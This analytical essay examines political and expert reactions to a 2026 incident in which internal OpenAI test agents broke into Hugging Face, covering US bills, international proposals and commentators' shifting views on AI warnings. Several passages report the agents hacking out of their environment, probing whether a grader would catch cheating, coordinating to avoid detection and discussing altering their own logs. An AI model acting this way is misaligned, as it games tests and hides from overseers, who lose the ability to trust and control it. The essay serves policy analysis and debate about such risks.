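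Seven Republicans joined the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that 26 House members founded on November 19. Its announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident was still influencing lawmakers four months later. But *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus wants "targeted" measures that won't hold back innovation. Even if all seven voted to override a veto, the Democrats could need 24 more Republicans.

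Members of Congress also disagree about who should write the law. Gallego proposed a Senate select committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Disputes like this can delay a law even when no committee objects to its contents.

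Despite all this, the proposals became stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what companies do.
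- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against others.

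SAFE is also the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of AI research. With government evaluators on site, this would come close to a verified limit on development, though only in the United States.

In July, lawmakers had proposed a kill switch and a reporting law, so this is a large change in five months. It suggests that a warning can make stronger measures respectable before any of them pass. But SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, and the need to avoid a veto will probably weaken the final text. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that pressure because he wants light rules.

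Another problem is that most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

### China, Britain and the European Union

Bessent discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September. In early October, Axios reported that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spread. Players in RAND's exercises had asked for a similar system. Such a system could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other.

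Under the system, the two countries would share information after something had gone wrong, but neither would have to limit what it built. Trump had said about a week earlier that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. Incident warnings may be all his administration would accept, though officials who exchange them regularly might find it easier to reach a broader agreement later.

Britain made a wider proposal on November 30, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

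The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so the Compact could reach most of the governments that matter. But it would need their consent, which usually leads to vague wording. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Putting the principles first would delay a reporting law that Britain could pass without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

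Before the incident, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act let the European Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's admission. Legislators had chosen that date two years earlier, so it wasn't a response to the break-in. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and it is less clear how far it covers an unreleased model being tested in America.

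China's draft export controls of October 16 are also poor evidence of a response, because they cover who outside China may get Chinese technology and would not limit what a Chinese company trains at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) does report that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim.

### A faster response to a different warning

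Officials acted sooner on another AI warning in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. In a joint statement that month, the companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards were unaffected, but they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

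Those standards largely explain the quick response. The US standards institute, NIST, began looking for cryptography that could withstand future quantum computers in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. The NSA set a timetable for sensitive networks in 2022. When AI found a weakness in the old methods, officials only had to tell people to carry out an existing plan sooner. Their response depended on about a decade of work, most of it done to prepare for a different threat.

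This supports the argument for having remedies ready before a warning comes. At the September hearing, a security executive gave a smaller example, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker's AI tried thousands of passwords and failed because the utility had replaced its default ones.

There are other possible explanations besides a ready remedy. The threat was easier to recognize because experts can check a mathematical weakness. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The NSA was also advising the operators of networks it was already responsible for. And better cryptography protects American secrets from China, so nobody could object that it would give China the lead.

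The year's other fast responses help distinguish between these explanations. In June the government had no technical fix for the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but it cut off access anyway. In the autumn, the New York Times reported that a former executive of a company that bought Nvidia's chips was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. The Commerce Department issued its interim rule on AI chips 18 days later. In all three cases an agency already had the authority it needed, and officials could present the action as protecting the country from foreigners. A limit on American developers has neither advantage. Three cases can't show which advantage matters more, but they suggest that drafting a remedy is not enough if no agency has the power to apply it.

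The cryptography case is also limited as a guide to controlling AI. Replacing weak cryptography makes networks harder to attack, but the models that found the weakness remain as capable as before. Later models may find weaknesses in systems for which nobody has spent ten years preparing a replacement. The NSA's advice, however good it was, therefore doesn't count on a scale that measures constraints on developers.

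### Five months, too short or too long

It is too early to call the response a failure by the usual standards of legislation. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and an AI law that took as long after July 2026 would pass in December 2027. Since July, lawmakers from both parties have moved from general concern to detailed bills, and a party that seems keener to regulate has won control of both chambers. An incrementalist can reasonably see this as the early part of an adequate response.

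The same record looks much worse beside forecasts of AI progress. Amodei's September forecast implies that agents might become able to take over much of the internet sometime between March and September 2027. Hobbhahn told senators that companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Even if Congress passed SAFE on the first day of the new session, most of it would not take effect until about ten months after September 2027. These forecasts may be wrong, but governments have not shown that they could act in time if the forecasts were right.

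On the optimistic reading, the six companies would meet their deadlines by the end of January 2027, and their auditors would report something useful during the year. A frontier AI bill would win enough Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Trump would sign it or accept it as part of a larger bill. The G20 would agree on a Compact that included incident reporting.

On the pessimistic reading, companies would hire auditors but publish little, and the stronger bills would fail in committee or in the Senate, or be vetoed by the president. A law might still pass, but it would probably only require reporting, or take effect after another generation or two of models had been released. Meanwhile, AI agents would cause more incidents, some involving models already in general use.

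A House vote would hardly help decide between the two views, because the Democrats can win one without Republican votes. Republican votes in the Senate and the date a law's main duties begin would be better evidence. If Congress passed binding rules by the summer and they took effect within months, the pessimists would have been wrong about how fast institutions can move, though some would still say the rules were too weak. If no federal duty on frontier developers is in force by the end of 2027, Congress will have taken longer than it did after the oil spill, and the optimists will no longer be able to explain the delay by saying that legislation takes time.

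## What each camp wrote before and after July 2026

Optimists and pessimists can both find support in what governments have done so far. Many in these camps wrote before July about what they expected from a warning, so their later writing shows whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed their minds.

### What pause advocates expected

Nate Soares of MIRI challenged the response claim in an October 2022 essay, posted under the username So8res. He assumed for the sake of argument that a warning would come, but doubted that governments would make good use of it, given how little they had done about risky virus research after COVID-19.

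Several people replied with predictions that can now be compared with events. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wasn't sure that warnings would ever come and didn't expect them to produce government policy. He hoped they would change the behaviour of AI companies that already took the risk seriously, and gave OpenAI and DeepMind as examples. Two forecasters who later helped write the "AI 2027" scenario made numerical predictions.

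- Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that people would put more resources into alignment and be more careful about capabilities, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough. The product is under 6%. Larsen guessed that the 80% was the biggest crux.
- Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning, 50% that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry out the plan, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference between doom and a good future. The product is about 0.7%.

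Larsen and Lifland disagreed greatly about arrival, but Lifland's low total comes mostly from the last step. (Their last steps aren't quite the same, because Lifland counted only worlds that would otherwise be doomed.)

Larsen thought AI researchers would be easier to persuade than governments, and predicted that a warning would lead OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were writing, offered to bet against the 80%. So far Hubinger and Larsen look right about who would act first, since OpenAI changed its conduct within weeks and Congress has passed nothing. But OpenAI has announced nothing close to the shift Larsen predicted. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Larsen could reply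 that he had a bigger warning in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set out a fuller argument in August 2025, in *Will there be warning shots?*. The first of its two main parts is about habituation. Around 2010, people sometimes argued that if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape, the world would surely take notice. Models have since done both in tests, and most people dismissed it. Each case came in the least worrying form possible. The model tried to escape in only a few runs, or in a contrived experiment, or may have been playing a role. The next case is only slightly worse than one people have already dismissed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. They expect escape attempts to become old news before one succeeds.

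They also don't expect the damage to grow in proportion to the danger. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to being human didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. There may be no stage when AI alarms everyone but is still too weak to be a threat.

The second part of the argument is that people will blame a disaster on something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that left humans time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and would have some feature that superintelligence lacks. For example, if a terrorist had tricked a model into helping, AI companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that a smarter one would fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept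 that a disaster could still lead to a ban, but probably only if people were already worried about superintelligence.

The events of July 2026 fit the first part of the argument badly in one respect, because an AI escaped and it was very big news. The argument did better inside OpenAI, where the people who saw the most warnings had become used to them. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an employee who said that the break-in looked from the outside like a big warning shot, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while".

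At first, events matched the second part. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how Nvidia, within days of OpenAI's admission, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI tools for defence. AI companies also signed an open letter that warned of more AI-enabled attacks and proposed giving more defenders AI that is good at hacking. The economist Joshua Gans, who quotes the letter in *It's worse* (2026), noticed that the one thing it didn't suggest was slowing AI development. But leaders of the same industry soon called for slower progress too, which a reader of only the companion text would not have expected.

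In 2025, the founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, described in more detail how a catastrophe caused by AI could be blamed on other things. In the example, an AI that runs intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. People would hear about one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have moved on or wouldn't believe it. Some might even start debating whether such patients should be kept alive. The next such event would cause less alarm, because people would think they had heard it before.

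On this view, an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can quickly see that it has happened, and know what to do next, so any benefit would be proportional to the work done beforehand. The campaigner also thought it callous to hope for a disaster.

The confusion in July ended much sooner than in the hospital story. OpenAI admitted its part within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI may have had little choice, because one company had nearly all the evidence and the police were already investigating. A disaster spread over many hospitals and suppliers, or one caused by a model that anyone can download, could easily take longer to explain.

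Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, is an example of a pause advocate whose demands changed little after a warning. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, he complained that governments were busy with everyday politics while AI accelerated. His later article of June 24, three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the break-in, was titled *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. On September 23, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that one had already come, but he was still calling for a prohibition.

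### What incrementalists were relying on

Some people have defended continued development because they expect warnings, some because they trust institutions, and some because they think the risk is low to begin with.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI who wrote *The Closing Window*) trusted institutions to respond to AI risk. In a November 2023 essay, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he objected that many stories of AI catastrophe assume society will notice the danger too late or do little about it. He thought this assumption already looked false, partly because of President Biden's executive order on AI safety, issued a few days earlier. He concluded that people worried about AI should work out which problems society would solve without them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation shows that an early response can disappear, but it doesn't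 refute Barnett, who was predicting a response that would grow with AI's abilities.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their case mostly on the risk being low. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They considered catastrophic misalignment a highly speculative risk. They wanted policy to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few developers because they thought this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

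They also made a version of the arrival claim, arguing that a company would want to see a system work reliably on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early and do little damage. The July break-in is a problem for this argument, because the agents got access to Hugging Face by hacking, without needing anyone to trust them with it. But the failure did fairly little damage, and OpenAI found it before relying on the model for anything important.

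OpenAI relied on learning from experience. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that releasing gradually stronger models would give people, governments and the company time to understand and adjust to them. He also wrote that it might at some point be important for the leading developers to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training. So the capability limits he and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 build on an idea he already had, and aren't simply a reaction to the events of July.

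The most capable model in the break-in was never going to be released. OpenAI called it an internal research prototype in a statement that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Gradual release teaches a company about the models it releases, but July's warning came from an internal one. So a company that wants to learn from experience has to watch its own internal tests as closely as it watches its customers, and OpenAI was not watching its tests that closely in June.

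Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued for working on frontier models mainly on the grounds that some safety problems appear only in very capable systems. It also considered that alignment might prove practically impossible. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In that scenario, the company's plan depends as much as any other plan on institutions acting on the warning.

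Gans relied on all three, and stated the conditions more clearly than the companies did. His views had been closer to those of the investor Marc Andreessen than to those of economists who wanted to slow AI down. Andreessen called slowing AI a form of murder because of the lives it could save. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's argument that slowing AI's development and use makes little sense, because some harms are hard to assess without using AI in the real economy. But the argument is much weaker if society can't withdraw AI or repair its effects later, because people would learn about a harm they could no longer undo.

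### Does mild harm count as good news?

The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little damage the July break-in did. According to Scott Alexander, Cowen also accepted Hugging Face's claim that an open Chinese model helped defend the company. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the attack had already succeeded by the time Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model, which then explained some technical details but didn't identify the attacker.

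Alexander objected more strongly to the comfort. He compared Cowen to a patient whose doctor has found early cancer and who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a slight cough. In another comparison, people have warned that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor, and when the first bomb hits an empty part of a ship, someone concludes that the attack isn't so bad. In a third, the first cloud of a hurricane brings only light rain. In each case the observer learns that the danger is real and that its first instance was mild. But people already know that cancers grow and that bombs kill, so they learn little from the first instance about how bad the danger is.

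An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI agents will never break out, a 25% chance that they will but never do serious harm, and a 25% chance that they will and eventually do. A mild break-out rules out the first possibility. If 90% of serious dangers begin mildly, the probability of serious harm rises from 25% to 47%. It would fall only if less than a third began mildly.

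But someone who was already certain that agents would break out, and gave the other two possibilities 50% each, should become slightly less worried, because the probability of serious harm falls from 50% to 47%. So Cowen's reasoning does apply to people like Alexander, who thought a break-out was obviously coming. Anyone who had doubted that it would happen should become more worried.

Alexander thought the harm was mild because the agents had got everything they wanted and gone back to their test. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped them, the mild harm would be real evidence that society can cope. METR's investigation later changed the account of what the agents wanted, and Casey Newton of Platformer corrected his earlier explanation of the attack. According to Gans, the agents were trying to find out whether the automated grader would catch them cheating, and some ended their own tasks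 early so that others could see how it reacted. They could do this without harming the public, so the lack of damage is weak evidence about what equally capable agents would do if their goal required damage.

### People who saw no warning

Some readers denied that the incident was evidence of any larger danger. When Newton wrote about it on Bluesky, hostile commenters made three main arguments, which he answers in Platformer.

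1. It was a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Newton replied that the company had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and attracted the attention of the police. Alexander added that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it pause training.
2. AI has no intentions, so there is nothing to worry about. Newton agreed that people who talk about what models want can let developers escape blame. But developers can be responsible for a model and still not fully control it.
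3. The model was imitating the science fiction and hacker stories in its training data. Newton thought this might be partly true, but that it would make the problem more worrying.

More careful critics accepted the facts but disputed their meaning. The law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026) that the real lesson was how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), criticised a popular essay that described the agents as a series of civilisations. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and concluded that developers must greatly improve their tests and the environments that contain the agents. Someone with that view might support strict rules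 on testing without seeing any need to limit what companies build.

Two months after METR reported on the investigation, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, still rejected the words "cheating" and "hacking". He wrote that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server.

Alexander had answered a similar objection in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He conceded that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, switched off some safeguards and perhaps built the test environment badly. But he argued that a misaligned AI was always likely to be one that pursued its task in ways nobody intended. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI turns the whole world into paperclips because it was told to make them. This is a good reply to the claim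 that following a logical path is harmless, but Seth could accept all of it and still think that better containment is enough.

Some people who worry about misalignment were cautious too. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the break-in couldn't show that such training fails, and people who claimed it did might look foolish later. He also thought alignment training might not have prevented the break-in.

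Klonick, Higgins and Seth know about the first incident but explain it in another way, so they don't recognize it as a warning. A second incident of the same kind would probably not persuade them either. An incident that ruled out their explanation might do more, for example if agents escaped from an environment that outside experts had already checked.

### People between the camps

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has never fitted either camp well. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expected early failures to teach researchers useful things about alignment, whereas Yudkowsky thought they could learn little from failures before the decisive one. But Christiano was much less confident that early failures would prompt governments to act. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there might be no "fire alarm", because experts might not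 reach a consensus until AI already posed a serious risk each year, and he thought there was a good chance the world would respond unproductively even if they did.

Forbes Australia reported that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July agents had done something very similar. But his warning was about how soon the danger would come, and someone could make it whether they expected institutions to respond strongly or weakly.

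In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of sensible government action at around 10%. On July 9, 2026, a week before Hugging Face's announcement, he, Larsen and four co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo already wanted a slowdown before July's warning, arguing that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

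The employees' letter on pacing made Kokotajlo more hopeful. His group sorts possible futures by how people prepare for superintelligence. Under Plan D, they muddle through. Under Plan C, one company takes the danger seriously and uses a lead of one to six months for hurried alignment research. Under Plan B, one country sabotages its rivals. Plans A and S are international agreements to slow or stop AI development. Kokotajlo wrote that the letter had made the better plans significantly more likely. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by between one and nine percentage points. Alexander agreed with the change and congratulated almost everyone involved.

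Soares dismissed the same letter as too little, too late, and Alexander told him to accept a win. Soares and Kokotajlo may disagree less than it seems, because Kokotajlo was comparing the letter with what he had expected and Soares with what he thought was necessary. A letter can raise the chance of survival by five points and still leave it far too low. In September, Soares still thought that if anyone built smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth would most likely die (*How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also wants superintelligence stopped, was somewhat more positive when world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that month. He wrote in *Statement* (2026) that calls for pacing were welcome but that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

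Alexander's view of the danger barely changed in July, and he found it hard to understand people whose views did. He was especially puzzled by Altman, who said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" although he had read the literature on AI risk for years. Such reactions gave Alexander hope, because many people who won't believe in an obvious problem until it happens do then pay attention, which should give humanity "a few extra chances". He doesn't expect a real superintelligence to provide such chances, because it would understand how people react to warnings and avoid giving one.

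Alexander's opinion of campaigning for a pause did change. In 2025 he had described Yudkowsky's turn to campaigning as a crazy long-term gamble, and after the employees' letter he wrote that it had gone mainstream. His view of when to slow down depended on capabilities, not on a warning. In 2023 some people had argued for saving a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. In July 2026 Alexander thought this argument had aged well and that it was time to start coordinating.

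### Who changed position

The table lists each person's or company's main statements by date. A dash marks a point on which the comparison lacks a clear statement.

| Who and when | Will a warning come? | Will people recognise it? | Will institutions respond well? | What would be adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | Assumed for argument | — | Doubtful | — |
| Soares, July and September 2026 | Signs are already here | — | The letter was too little, too late | Nobody builds superhuman AI with current methods |
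| Yudkowsky and Soares, August 2025 | Maybe | It will probably be unclear | Doubtful without preparation | A halt |
| Founder of PauseAI US, 2025 | Nobody should count on it | Only if campaigners have prepared them | In proportion to that preparation | A pause |
| Miotti, June 2026 | — | — | — | A treaty banning superintelligence |
| Miotti, August and September 2026 | One has come | — | Nobody is prepared | A prohibition |
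| Matthew Barnett, 2023 | — | They already are | Yes, increasingly | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Faulty systems fail early | — | Ordinary institutions can mostly cope | Resilience |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Gradual release will teach lessons | — | Society will have time to adjust | Perhaps review and agreed limits later |
| OpenAI, July to November 2026 | One has come | It missed early signs itself | — | Agreed limits on capability |
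| Anthropic, 2023 | Research may reveal the danger | Anthropic would raise the alarm | The plan depends on it | Depends on how hard alignment is |
| Amodei, September to November 2026 | One has come | Other companies may dismiss it | — | Pacing backed by law, without a pause |
| Gans, before 2026 | Wait for evidence | — | People should act once harm is close | — |
| Gans, August 2026 | It has come | Yes, in his own case | There are no good options | — |
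| Christiano, 2022 | Useful failures, but perhaps no alarm | Perhaps too late | Good chance that they won't | — |
| Kokotajlo, 2022 | — | — | About a 10% chance | — |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | — | — | More likely since the letter | An international slowdown |
| Cowen, July 2026 | — | Took comfort from the mild harm | — | — |
| Alexander, July 2026 | One has come, and more may | Yes, once it happens | Early signs are good | A coordinated slowdown |

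Soares, Miotti, Alexander, Amodei and OpenAI all treat what happened as a warning, but they still disagree about whether to stop, slow down together or continue under agreed limits. So whether any warning would come wasn't the source of their disagreement, or at least not the only one. If it had been, their policies should have converged once they agreed that one had come.

The camps' positions came somewhat closer after July 2026, almost entirely because OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards pacing. Soares and Miotti asked for the same things as before. This would make sense if the companies had been waiting for evidence and pause advocates thought they already had enough. But the companies' leaders had begun proposing regulation before they knew about the break-in, so it is hard to say how much of the change the events of July caused.

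Gans is a much clearer example of someone to whom the arrival of a warning mattered. He had argued for waiting until there was evidence and then acting decisively. On August 30, after reading the METR and Redwood report, he wrote that the moment had come much faster than he had imagined. He worried most about how agents had worked together to avoid being caught. They had discussed altering their own logs, which investigators later used to reconstruct what they had done. The warning had the effect on Gans that incrementalists hope for, though it took a published investigation as well as the incident, and it also left him without a policy he was confident in.

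This comparison covers only a warning the size of July's. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that a *clear* warning would come, and people who are still unmoved might change their minds if AI agents killed thousands. The comparison also can't show how the incident affected Barnett or Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote their essays well before it. Their reactions would be among the most useful to have, because people who think the risk is low have the most to learn from a warning. Public writers may also be slower than others to change their minds, since they have published positions to defend.

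Gans's view deserves extra weight because he had committed in print to changing it if the evidence came. But even he hadn't said what would count as evidence. If July's harm had been a little smaller, or METR's report less detailed, he could have kept waiting without contradicting anything he had written.
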